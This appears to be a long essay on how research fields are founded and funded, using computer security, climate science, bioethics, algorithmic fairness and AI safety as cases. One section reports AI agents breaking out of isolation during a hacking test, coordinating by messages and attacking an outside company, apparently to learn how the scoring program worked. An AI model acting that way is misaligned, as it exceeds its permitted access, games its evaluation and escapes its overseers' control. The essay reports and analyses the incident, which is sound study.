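On 2 November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell released a worm, a program that copied itself across the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. It destroyed no files, but so many copies ran at once that infected machines became almost unusable. Press reports put the number infected at 6,000. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by Congress's auditors, traced that figure to an estimate that 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been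 infected. Someone had then applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely. He put the cost anywhere between $100,000 and $10 million.

A prepared but unofficial group of programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere took the worm apart and sent out repairs, and most sites were clear within two days. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, the evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency, brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators. According to the center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), they unanimously made 11 recommendations, the first of which was to set up a coordination centre that site managers could call at any hour. They acknowledged that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, had defeated the worm.

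DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that had created the network's forerunner, moved faster than the security agencies. Six days after the attack, two of its computer scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, sent its head a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Communications of the ACM. On 14 November a DARPA official ran into the director of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start the team there, according to Claims Journal (2015). DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, in December. Its coordination centre was to connect experts with affected sites, help find and repair security flaws, and make users more aware of security.

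Some of the interest predated the Morris worm of November 1988. GAO dated the congressional request for its review to 14 October, almost three weeks before the attack, although it settled the review's scope in later discussions with the subcommittee chairman's office. Officials had also recently dealt with a German hacker who had broken into American systems in 1986. In that case, some system operators refused to believe that anyone had got in.

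In December 1987, eleven months before the Morris worm, a program disguised as a Christmas greeting spread by email through corporate and university mainframes and clogged networks worldwide (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003). When the worm arrived, users still did not know whom to tell. The two attacks probably drew different responses because the greeting did much of its harm inside IBM's own network, which the company could clean up itself, while the worm struck laboratories that federal agencies paid for, over networks those agencies ran. DARPA therefore had both a reason to act and the money. The earlier attack may also have helped to make the later one persuasive, which would fit the finding that windows open after repeated experience.

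Anderson's panel had wanted computers whose design made whole classes of attack impossible, but CERT's job was to react to attacks and get known flaws repaired. The worm gave good grounds for this approach, since it used guessable passwords, faults in ordinary utility programs and a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password. Soon afterwards, intruders entered several sites through another known flaw, for which one supplier had sent out a repair in October. Some managers had not installed it on every machine, and other suppliers had not yet produced one. A mathematically verified design would have done little to protect sites that used other systems.

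CERT, the response team, was a lasting success as an institution. Its founders expected many such teams, and in 1990 an international forum began to connect them. Communications of the ACM later reported that the forum had 313 member teams in 68 countries. But after CERT opened, GAO's auditors still thought that nobody was responsible for security policy across the Internet, and they asked the president's science adviser to organize an interagency group.

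Universities took about ten years longer to pay attention. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist, wrote one of the first full analyses of the worm. In *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost, 2013), he recalled being told as a student that security offered no academic career outside cryptography and formal methods. After the worm, "work that I'd been doing all along suddenly became very relevant". Purdue sent out more than 1,900 copies of his analysis in six months, and companies began to pay for his research. His own discipline was slower to change. Reviewers for the field's main academic conference rejected a paper on a practical tool for detecting tampered files because, as he remembered it, the tool had already been built and worked. In 1998 he asked everyone he knew in the field and concluded that American universities were producing about three doctorates in security a year.

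Georgia Tech, which wanted to hold an event on computer security with the former senator Sam Nunn, discussed hiring Spafford to run a centre there. Purdue's provost responded by offering him one at Purdue, and in 1998 the Lilly Endowment gave it $4.5 million. The rival offer and the foundation's money mattered more than the worm did directly, which is close to what Frickel and Gross would predict. CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a post on the centre's blog, says that until the late 1990s many people regarded security as a matter of careful housekeeping, and that only further attacks changed their minds. Most of this testimony comes from Spafford and the centre he founded, and founders have some reason to remember resistance, but the rough count of doctorates supports their account.

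### Hansen's testimony and the founding of the IPCC

Climate change fits Birkland's definition poorly because it is slow and its harms are spread over the world. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 also fell outside the classic definition, although it greatly affected Congress and the press. When a problem develops slowly, advocates sometimes use a sudden event to tie the trend to a particular date.

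On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) also said that scientists could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence. Much of the United States was then suffering from heat and drought. According to the report that the Associated Press (2018) republished, he said the greenhouse effect could not be blamed for the current drought, but such droughts would become more common.

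Hansen had testified to the same committee in November 1987, but press coverage was fairly limited, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In an interview quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, he recalled someone from the committee saying afterwards that it ought to hold such hearings in summer. An aide to Senator Tim Wirth, who organized the June hearing, told Grist (2008) that the staff had tried to work out when Washington would be really hot. The temperature reached 101 degrees Fahrenheit on the day of the hearing, and 15 television cameras were in the room.

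The heat and the planning probably made most of the difference, since the witness, committee and subject were the same. Hansen's claims in June may have been firmer, and more data had come in, but seven months of evidence seems unlikely to account for most of it. Within weeks, members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to rally other countries against global warming (Columbia Magazine, 2008). Congress did not go on to cap emissions.

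It is tempting to add the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded the same year, to the list of results. The chronology rules out most of that. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces the panel's origin to a meeting of scientists at Villach, Austria, in 1985, which agreed that warming in the first half of the next century could exceed any in human history. After that:

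- Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, began consulting on a climate treaty and wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action.
- In July 1986 the international bodies behind the Villach meeting set up a six-member advisory group. It had, in the words of its member Bert Bolin, "no money and no muscle".
- American agencies discussed Tolba's letter and could not agree on how serious the problem was. Their compromise was to recommend an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science.
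- In May 1987 the World Meteorological Organization's governing bodies adopted the idea, and the Environment Programme soon endorsed it.

So governments had decided to create the panel 13 months before Hansen spoke. American motives were mixed. Skodvin notes in *Origin and Design* that the Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it, and suggests that the US government wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions. Allan (2014), reviewing the literature on climate governance, likewise describes the panel as a way to "reassert governmental control" over the science.

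The summer of 1988 probably did make governments care more about the panel once it existed. Allan's review lists the North American heat wave among the things that built the will to act, and the Environmental Defense Fund also cites the drought, Hansen's testimony and the ozone hole as reasons for American concern. But the prepared group in this case included diplomats and agency officials as well as scientists, and they had settled the panel's main features beforehand. They chose to have it assess what scientists knew, a task that officials could agree on even when they disagreed about emissions.

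### A news story, a reactor and a comet

ProPublica's "Machine Bias", the 2016 report on risk scores, was closer to Kingdon's powerful symbol than to a sudden disaster, since courts had been using such scores for years. The journalists paired photographs and criminal records of black and white defendants with their software-generated scores, and published data on thousands of people from one Florida county. Fairness researchers were ready for it because Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had published a mathematical definition of fair treatment in 2012, and the fairness workshops were under way. Within months, Kleinberg's group and Chouldechova had produced their proofs about conflicting definitions.

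The FAccT conference would quite likely have been founded without the article, because the workshops were already growing. The article changed the example that researchers used. Its Florida data became a standard test for new methods, partly because researchers could download it, and that drew effort towards comparing error rates in yes-or-no predictions. Mathematicians gave less attention to whether courts should score defendants at all. Data about police patrols or bail hearings might have led them to study different questions.

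The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, rescued a method that regulators had recently backed away from. (Reactor safety is a separate field from the prevention of nuclear war, but it offers the clearest example of an event reviving an existing idea.) In 1975 a study led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen had estimated the chances of a serious reactor accident by probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst using this method starts with a fault, lists the safety systems that should respond, and multiplies the chances that each one fails. If a certain leak occurs once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency pump fails one time in 100, and the operators fail to correct the problem one time in 10, the sequence has a frequency of

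1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

The numbers here are invented, and multiplying them works only if each figure accounts for the failures before it. A fault that disables the pump may also mislead the operators, in which case the last figure could be far higher than one in 10.

In 1978 a review panel found that Rasmussen's group had greatly understated its uncertainties, though the panel approved of the general method. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and operators who misread the state of the reactor cut back the emergency cooling water. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while Rasmussen's study had given more weight to small leaks and human error, which were both involved in the accident.

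Official inquiries after the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic methods, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gradually built them into regulation. The accident showed that Rasmussen's way of listing accidents had caught something the older approach had neglected, though a single event could hardly show that his numbers were right. The president's commission of inquiry put most emphasis on people, including training, management and the attitudes of regulators, and the industry set up its own institute to improve these. The accident therefore supported more than one account of reactor safety. Probabilistic assessment worked better for parts engineers could count, such as valves and pumps, than for problems such as organizational complacency.

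In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The collision showed officials and the public at the same time the harm that such an impact could do. In 1992, at the request of Congress, a NASA group had proposed a network of telescopes to find asteroids that might hit the Earth, but the proposal had not received funding. During the impacts, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the larger objects within ten years. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within a decade.

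The four-year wait suggests that the comet was one of several influences, since 1998 also brought a widely reported asteroid scare and two Hollywood films about impacts. The surveys focused on asteroids with orbits near the Earth's, which telescopes could finish cataloguing. These asteroids come round repeatedly, so astronomers can find them decades ahead. Comets from the outer solar system may give only a year or two of warning, or less, and the surveys were not designed to address that problem, although a comet had drawn attention to the danger.

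### ChatGPT, Bletchley and the Hugging Face breach

AI safety also had a quiet period, which most accounts say ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A popular product is not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, but ChatGPT fits Kingdon's broader idea that a policymaker's personal experience can push a problem forward, because ministers and legislators could type a question and judge the answer for themselves. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, released in 2020, worked on similar principles and impressed researchers, but governments did not respond with anything like a safety institute. They responded differently to ChatGPT partly because it performed better, but surely in large part because anyone could use it.

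In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was a deliberate attempt to frame AI as comparable to two risks that governments already accepted, and its signatories had the status that Frickel and Gross consider important. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognizing that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

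The British government announced its AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, but as with the IPCC, the work had begun earlier. The institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced models, to which the government had committed £100 million in April 2023, before the extinction statement. The statement and the summit may have influenced the institute's agenda more than its creation. Researchers worried about extreme risks had been proposing tests for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, and testing became the institute's central task. Other risks of AI, such as unfair decisions by software already in use, also had advocates, but the summit was not mainly about those.

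The breach of July 2026 fits Birkland's definition much better. During a test of their hacking ability, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators at METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models breached three organizations during badly configured tests. As in 1988, officials were looking at a series of incidents.

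The early responses came mostly from bodies that already existed. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and a US senator opened an inquiry into the breach in September. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it doesn't count as a response. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but several other incidents and warnings had followed the breach by then, so the accord is hard to attribute to the breach alone.

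These measures turned attention towards containment and cyber risk. It is harder to say whether they drew attention away from other concerns, because three months is too short for a change to show in grants, posts and published papers. Containment is also closer to AI safety's founding worry, that systems would escape human control, than CERT's repairs were to Anderson's secure kernel, because agents that get out of a test are a small, real instance of such an escape.

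The breach has two possible explanations, which call for different research. One is that OpenAI's barriers failed, and the remedy is stronger isolation, monitoring and emergency response. The other is that training produced agents that would attack an outside company during a test. METR's investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, which is similar to the reward hacking that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described. Better barriers would help with such agents but would not change the training that produced them.

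## How funders create research fields

Funders will partly determine whether researchers respond to the Hugging Face breach by working on barriers or on training. After several years of grants for one approach, researchers in the field can come to see the problem as the funder does.

### From a call for proposals to a panel of judges

The National Science Foundation pays for much of the basic research in American universities, but it had no programme for computer security until 2001. Carl Landwehr, a computer scientist who had worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, became the programme's director that autumn.

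The NSF started the programme with a call for proposals that named the problem Trusted Computing. It offered to fund work on secure and reliable information systems, including ways to assess whether a system deserves trust. Because the call covered reliability as well as security, people who studied accidental failures could apply alongside people who studied attacks. The call was less useful to an economist who wanted to know why companies left known flaws unrepaired.

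Applicants then described their work in the call's terms. A researcher who has spent years proving programs correct can present the same proofs as evidence that a system deserves trust. At first this may be only a change of wording, but successful applicants have promised particular results and will spend the next few years producing them. The call drew about 140 proposals (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2022, *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)*). The NSF had expected to make 20 to 25 awards but made about 37 from a budget of just under $5 million, or roughly $130,000 each.

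University grants pay for graduate students, who learn the methods their supervisors proposed and later apply for similar grants. By the time of its *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation*, the call for proposals for the successor to Trusted Computing, the NSF listed training students and faculty among the programme's goals.

Funders also need people to judge the applications. In *Correspondence from Carl Landwehr*, Landwehr (2001) invited his "colleagues and friends" to apply and to help him staff the review panels. Few other people knew the subject well enough, so the judges came largely from the group whose work already fitted the programme. Some of the officials who gave out security grants also helped to run the field's main academic conference. Neumann, Bishop and colleagues, in *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium*, list 12 people who attended that conference and promoted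 security research from inside the government, five of whom had also helped to organize it. A newcomer with a different idea of the problem might therefore have to persuade the same small group both to fund the work and to publish it.

Building a research field takes years, however much money is available. In October 2001 William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told a House committee that no agency had ever considered itself responsible for basic research on computer security, according to Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say* (2001). He doubted that the field could spend $100 million if it got the money at once. Short-term programmes had failed to attract talented people, and he wanted a commitment long enough to draw in serious scientists. Nobody knew how much was being spent on the field, but Terry Benzel, an industry research manager,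 thought it needed about ten times as much.

### The security agencies' money

Security researchers had funders before 2001, most of them military. According to Neumann and colleagues, almost the only funders before 1980 were Roger Schell's Air Force group, the National Bureau of Standards, a Navy official, the NSA and ARPA (now DARPA). From 1973 to 1980, the NSA paid SRI to design a "provably secure" operating system.

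MacKenzie and Pottinger found that researchers with NSA grants could not openly say where the money came from, and that NSA staff at technical meetings usually could not say where they worked. Frickel and Gross count money and prestige among the resources a movement needs. An anonymous grant supplies only the money, because a young professor could hardly impress a hiring committee with a funder he could not name.

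Schell's group worked more openly, but it lost its funding in 1976. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest this was because his superiors did not see why the Air Force should solve a problem that the whole Defense Department shared. Without their full support, Congress also became harder to persuade.

Stephen Walker, who had moved from the NSA to ARPA in 1974, tried to restart the work from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he launched the Computer Security Initiative in 1978. To protect communications, the NSA traditionally decided what it needed, had a contractor's staff cleared for secret work and told the company exactly what to build. Walker instead wanted the government to pay for open research in universities and companies, persuade manufacturers to make secure systems as ordinary products, and then evaluate the results. In 1980 he described program verification as the initiative's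 main technical activity, so the mathematical approach of Anderson's panel gained a second backer.

Walker proposed putting the evaluation centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, with money from both the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. In August 1980 he explained this to Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, who pounded his desk and said he would go to the president to stop it. Inman then offered to support Walker's earlier plan for a centre inside the NSA, and agreed that it should not work in the agency's usual way. Walker did not know that Inman had already settled the compromise privately with Walker's boss.

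The centre kept its independence for only a few years. A reorganization in 1985 merged the NSA's work on computer and communications security, and in 1990 the agency absorbed the centre's research and evaluation. Official approval also hampered the verification tools that government money had helped to create. Their makers had to convert them to run on the centre's Multics system just as users were moving to stand-alone machines, and export controls then restricted who could obtain them.

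In the summer of 1980 Inman was also in dispute with the NSF. The NSF had agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment but would not accept objections without reasons, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of a now-standard encryption method, arguing that publishing the results would harm national security. He suggested that they seek NSA support instead. The NSF funded both. Adleman's award required him to let officials review any potentially secret results before he published them, and MIT, Rivest's university, negotiated different wording for his award.

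Cryptographers could therefore publish work that one powerful agency disliked, because another agency was willing to fund it. Designers of secure kernels had no alternative funder when the Air Force money stopped. The NSA later started its own open grant programme for cryptography and made the first award in fiscal year 1982.

### Civilian money for security and climate

In an interview with the computing society ACM (2025), Landwehr said that security funding outside the Defense Department really began with the NSF programme. Its successor, Cyber Trust, had about $30 million and was to fund up to three large centres as well as teams and individuals, according to Government Executive's *NSF unveils new cybersecurity research initiative* (2003). By 2022 the programme had been renamed twice more, had over 1,000 active awards worth nearly $400 million in total, and drew on half a dozen of the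 NSF's research directorates.

As the programme widened, the original design problem became a small part of it. At a panel for the programme's twentieth anniversary, Trent Jaeger of Pennsylvania State University said that his graduate students knew nothing of the secure operating systems of the 1970s, although people building software today face the same kinds of threat. He suggested funding studies of how to build a program securely from beginning to end. His complaint suggests that a field can become large and well funded while losing some of what its founders learned. The wider programme also had benefits that few people would want to give up. Another panelist, Tadayoshi Kohno, credited NSF-funded research with making millions of cars and many medical devices safer.

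The NSA influenced universities without giving them grants. In May 1999 it named seven universities, including Purdue, as Centers of Academic Excellence (NSA, 1999), judging them by criteria based on the government's training standards for national security systems. More than 400 institutions now hold the designation, according to CAE Community's *The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C) Program's History*. The NSA does not pay them, but the designation lets them compete for government scholarship grants, and they must reapply every five years. The programme grew out of a shortage of staff for the intelligence agencies, and it added a designation for research only in 2008.

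American climate research grew through several agencies at once. President George H. W. Bush started the US Global Change Research Program in 1989, and Congress wrote it into law the next year. It coordinates the climate work of more than a dozen agencies, each with its own budget, and through most of the 1990s they spent over $1 billion a year. NASA's satellites took the largest share. In 2007 a National Research Council review found that research on how people cause climate change and respond to it had never received more than about 3 percent of the programme's research budget. This probably resulted more from the programme's structure than from a deliberate decision, since agencies that already ran satellites and ocean surveys asked for money to run more of them, and no agency saw the human side as its main job.

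### Bioethics and the foundations

Foundations can move earlier than governments because they do not have to persuade a legislature. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early support to the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, which ran workshops, took in visiting scholars and published what became the leading journal in bioethics. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s and thinks they probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. (The Ford and MacArthur foundations later supported arms-control research in a similar way.)

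His impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them, but he says this is hard to know and that people can reasonably dispute how important philanthropy was. The spread of ethics committees gives some reason for doubt. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 larger hospitals, only 4.3 percent had one. A presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law for doing so, and by 1985 the share had reached 60 percent. Court cases and government pressure drove this growth more than foundation grants did.

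But the foundations had paid for much of what the new committees and courses used. Tom Beauchamp, the main author of the Belmont Report on the ethics of research, worked at the Kennedy Institute. When medical schools began to require ethics courses, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which he wrote with James Childress, was already available. Students learned to reason from principles such as autonomy and justice instead of the American Medical Association's code. So the money may have affected who gave hospitals ethics advice and what they taught more than whether hospitals wanted it.

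Muehlhauser also studied law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules. Conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, much of it to elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt they had to keep up. The same donors had more trouble with law firms set up to argue for free markets. These firms had close ties to local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when state intervention favoured their companies. A 1980 report to one foundation recommended relying less on business money.

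### Companies and the fairness researchers

In 2001 Eugene Spafford told Congress that academics disliked taking company money for security research because the results became proprietary and they could not publish them. Companies that paid for fairness research usually allowed publication, but the research was often about their own products.

In March 2019 the NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. Two months earlier, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had published an audit in which Amazon's face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed their method. The NSF's reviewers, not Amazon, were to choose the projects, but Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* that the company could still promote the projects that suited it. The arrangement protected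 individual applicants from Amazon's judgment better than it protected the call for proposals from Amazon's influence. The call invited work on making AI systems fairer and had little obvious room for someone who thought a company should not sell a system at all.

The dispute over Google's sponsorship of the FAccT conference concerned Google's treatment of its own researchers. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its AI ethics team and a founder of FAccT, after a disagreement over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said that she had resigned. It dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, and within weeks FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. The conference published the paper in March 2021.

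In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft argued that companies could gain influence over the conference through sponsorship, grants to researchers and their own employees' participation. They compared fairness research with medicine and public health, where people have long worried about companies paying for the evaluation of their own products. A 2017 Cochrane review gives this comparison some support. It found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. But influence on fairness research would be much harder to measure, because it would mostly affect which questions people ask, whereas a drug trial tests one product and a reviewer can count the favourable results.

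FAccT has responded with rules and disclosure. ACM FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters* shows that a sponsorship policy already governed the 2019 conference, and the conference disclosed its funding sources for 2022 and 2023. Such rules can limit what a sponsor gets for its gift, but they can do little about salaries, which gave Google its power over Gebru. Gebru's case also counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, since several of the paper's authors worked at Google and the conference published their criticism anyway. It doesn't show whether their former colleagues would write another such paper.

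### Who pays for AI safety

For most of its history, AI safety outside the AI companies has depended heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million over five months for technical research and listed 21 areas in which it wanted proposals. This was much more specific than Trusted Computing's broad invitation, because the funder's staff had divided the problem into parts before anyone applied.

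Open Philanthropy had also tried working through the NSF. In 2023 the two launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a jointly funded $20 million programme whose first 11 awards totalled $10.9 million. As in the Amazon programme, a private donor with a strong interest in the subject shared the cost and the NSF ran the review. Open Philanthropy gained respectability as well as research, because hiring committees that have never heard of AI safety still value an NSF grant. In return, the programme used the NSF's language. Applicants had to give rigorous evidence that their systems would behave safely, including on unfamiliar inputs, which a researcher could do with work on self-driving cars. Someone interested in machines much more capable than people would have had to connect that interest to existing systems.

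In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until that February, announced its Alignment Project with £15 million. It invited specialists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science to work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business also supported it, so the funders again include companies whose systems are being studied.

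The developers also employ many safety researchers, but they do not regularly publish what this costs. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to controlling systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to what it called AI resilience, without saying how much would go to each. Even a small part of that sum would exceed all the public and philanthropic programmes described here.

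### When a patron leaves

The fields differ in how many payers they have, but also in whether another payer could take over.

| Field | Main payers | What could replace the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security, 1976 | Air Force, NSA, ARPA | Little, until Walker's initiative in 1978 |
| Bioethics, 1970s | Several foundations, a federal humanities agency | Other foundations, and later medical schools |
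| Climate science | Many American agencies, other governments | Other governments, in part |
| Algorithmic fairness | NSF, technology companies, foundations | Companies, with the problems above |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving, AI developers, British government | Developers, if they chose to |

More than a dozen agencies funded American climate science, but that gave it little protection because they all answer to one president. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract that supplied most of the Global Change Research Program's staff and dismissed the nearly 400 researchers who were preparing the next national climate assessment. That December it said it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which the NSF funds.

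Counting agencies is misleading, as a calculation like the one for reactor accidents shows. Suppose each of four funders has a 10 percent chance of abandoning a subject in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four abandon it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If one person decides for all of them, it is 1 in 10. These figures are invented, but the American agencies were much closer to the second case than one would expect from their separate budgets.

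Fairness researchers were exposed in another way, because grant applicants had learned to describe their work in the funder's terms, and in 2025 those terms began to count against them. In February the *Washington Post* reported that NSF staff were searching active grants for words that might conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes, including "biased", which is also an ordinary term in statistics. In April the NSF said it would no longer support work on diversity or misinformation that did not match its new priorities, and it cancelled more than 1,000 grants within weeks. *Wired* had reported in March that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed references to AI safety and AI fairness from an agreement for outside researchers.

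The courts and Congress limited the cuts. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore many grants to University of California researchers. The administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress cut it only slightly. Still, a court order cannot easily bring back a doctoral student who has left, and researchers who have lost a grant this way will think carefully before writing "bias" in their next application.

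AI safety has already lost a funder suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried financed, made more than $130 million in grants and investments in 2022, many of them related to AI. When his exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, some grantees never received promised money, and others worried that creditors would demand repayment. Open Philanthropy helped some of the grantees, which left the field more dependent on it. A fall in the value of AI companies could also reduce the field's two largest sources of money at the same time, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and the developers' safety budgets depend on their commercial success.

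## A separate conference or a place in the main ones

A researcher with a grant still needs somewhere to publish the results. In computer science that is usually a conference, because conferences review and publish full papers, and hiring committees count these much as committees in other sciences count journal articles. People starting a new field can send their work to the main conferences of the larger discipline or set up their own conference or journal.

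### What a field gains and loses

A field with its own conference gets reviewers who know the subject. Suppose that 5 percent of the reviewers at a large conference understand a new topic, and that each paper gets three reviewers, assigned at random. The chance that at least one of them understands a paper on that topic is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. At a dedicated conference where 80 percent understand the topic, it is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 percent. Real organizers match papers to reviewers' interests, which narrows the gap, but they can only choose from people who have agreed to review.

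The venue also gives members publications to list in job applications, which help if the hiring committee has heard of it. By reviewing one another's papers year after year, members come to agree on what counts as good evidence. Students meet possible supervisors and employers there, which provides the sustained contact with recruits that Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs.

The rest of the discipline can stay away from a separate conference. Most people who attend a conference on unfair algorithms already think that algorithms can be unfair. A paper at a main conference can reach thousands of researchers who weren't looking for the subject, but its reviewers will judge it by what the discipline already values, such as a better score on a standard test. Founders of a field therefore have to balance control over standards against influence on the larger discipline.

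### The security symposium and the cryptographers

In 1980 Stan Ames and George Davida organized a meeting on computer security, and 50 people came. It became the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, sponsored by the engineers' professional society of that name. According to Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer (2014), in *The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in Retrospect*, the early participants thought they were on the way to solving the problem. By 2013 the symposium had more than 450 attendees and had outgrown the hotel where it spent its first three decades.

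At first the symposium included cryptographers, who design codes and study how hard they are to break. The cryptographers had little in common with the people who designed secure operating systems. After a cryptography session in 1981, all the panelists left the room to talk privately and missed the next panel, on operating systems and formal methods. The organizers responded in 1982 by putting all three subjects into one panel.

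That didn't keep the theorists at the symposium. Their own annual conference, Crypto, had begun in Santa Barbara in 1981, and they soon had their own association too. At Crypto they could expect a reviewer to follow a long proof, and they could insist that authors state exactly which mathematical problem an attacker would have to solve. Neumann and colleagues think the symposium may have inspired Crypto, and they report that the deep theoretical work has stayed there.

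The separation made it easier for each group to overlook what the other knew. A proof about a code doesn't help if the program that uses the code leaves the key where an intruder can read it. The security researcher Dorothy Denning warned in 1999 that attackers hack systems "outside the models' assumptions", and her warning applied to designers of provably secure operating systems as much as to cryptographers.

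Some cryptography later came back to the symposium, largely through its applications. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much. It sorts 13,134 papers from 11 leading security conferences, published between 1980 and 2023, into 100 topics. It leaves out the cryptography conferences as too theoretical, so the old division still affects how people measure the field. Even so, the third-largest topic, with 423 papers, was the analysis of cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to prove their identity or agree on a key. Another 231 papers dealt with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. Some of these researchers had probably never left, but the figures show that a field can move its theory elsewhere and still publish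 on the uses of that theory.

The symposium helped its members' careers. Neumann and colleagues say it has unusual influence with tenure committees. They aren't sure why, but suggest its age, its mixture of theory and practice, and its connection to a major professional society. Its acceptance rate may also play a part. For many years the symposium accepted well under 15 percent of submissions, while other leading security conferences accepted 15 to 20 percent. Much of the difference arose because the symposium held one session at a time, which limited the number of talks. Neumann and colleagues wonder whether getting a good paper accepted had become partly a matter of luck.

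In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A hiring committee that counts papers at selective conferences is therefore relying on a fairly noisy signal, whether the papers come from a separate conference or a main one.

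Control over standards could also work against the field's own members. Reviewers for security's own main conference rejected Eugene Spafford's practical tool. Neumann and colleagues say the symposium later moved from mostly academic research towards a better balance with practical work.

A dedicated conference did not make security grow quickly, either. After adjusting for the number of conferences, Demir and colleagues found that the number of papers grew only about 1 percent a year from 1980 to 2003, then 7 percent a year in the following decade and nearly 12 percent from 2014 to 2023. The slow period matches Spafford's low count of new doctorates, and faster growth came after the National Science Foundation had started its programme. The symposium probably kept a small community together until money and students arrived, but it did not keep researchers on their original problem. Papers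 on trusted systems, the subject of Anderson's panel, increased in the 1980s and became less common after 2004, while researchers turned to malicious software and mobile phones.

### From a workshop to FAccT

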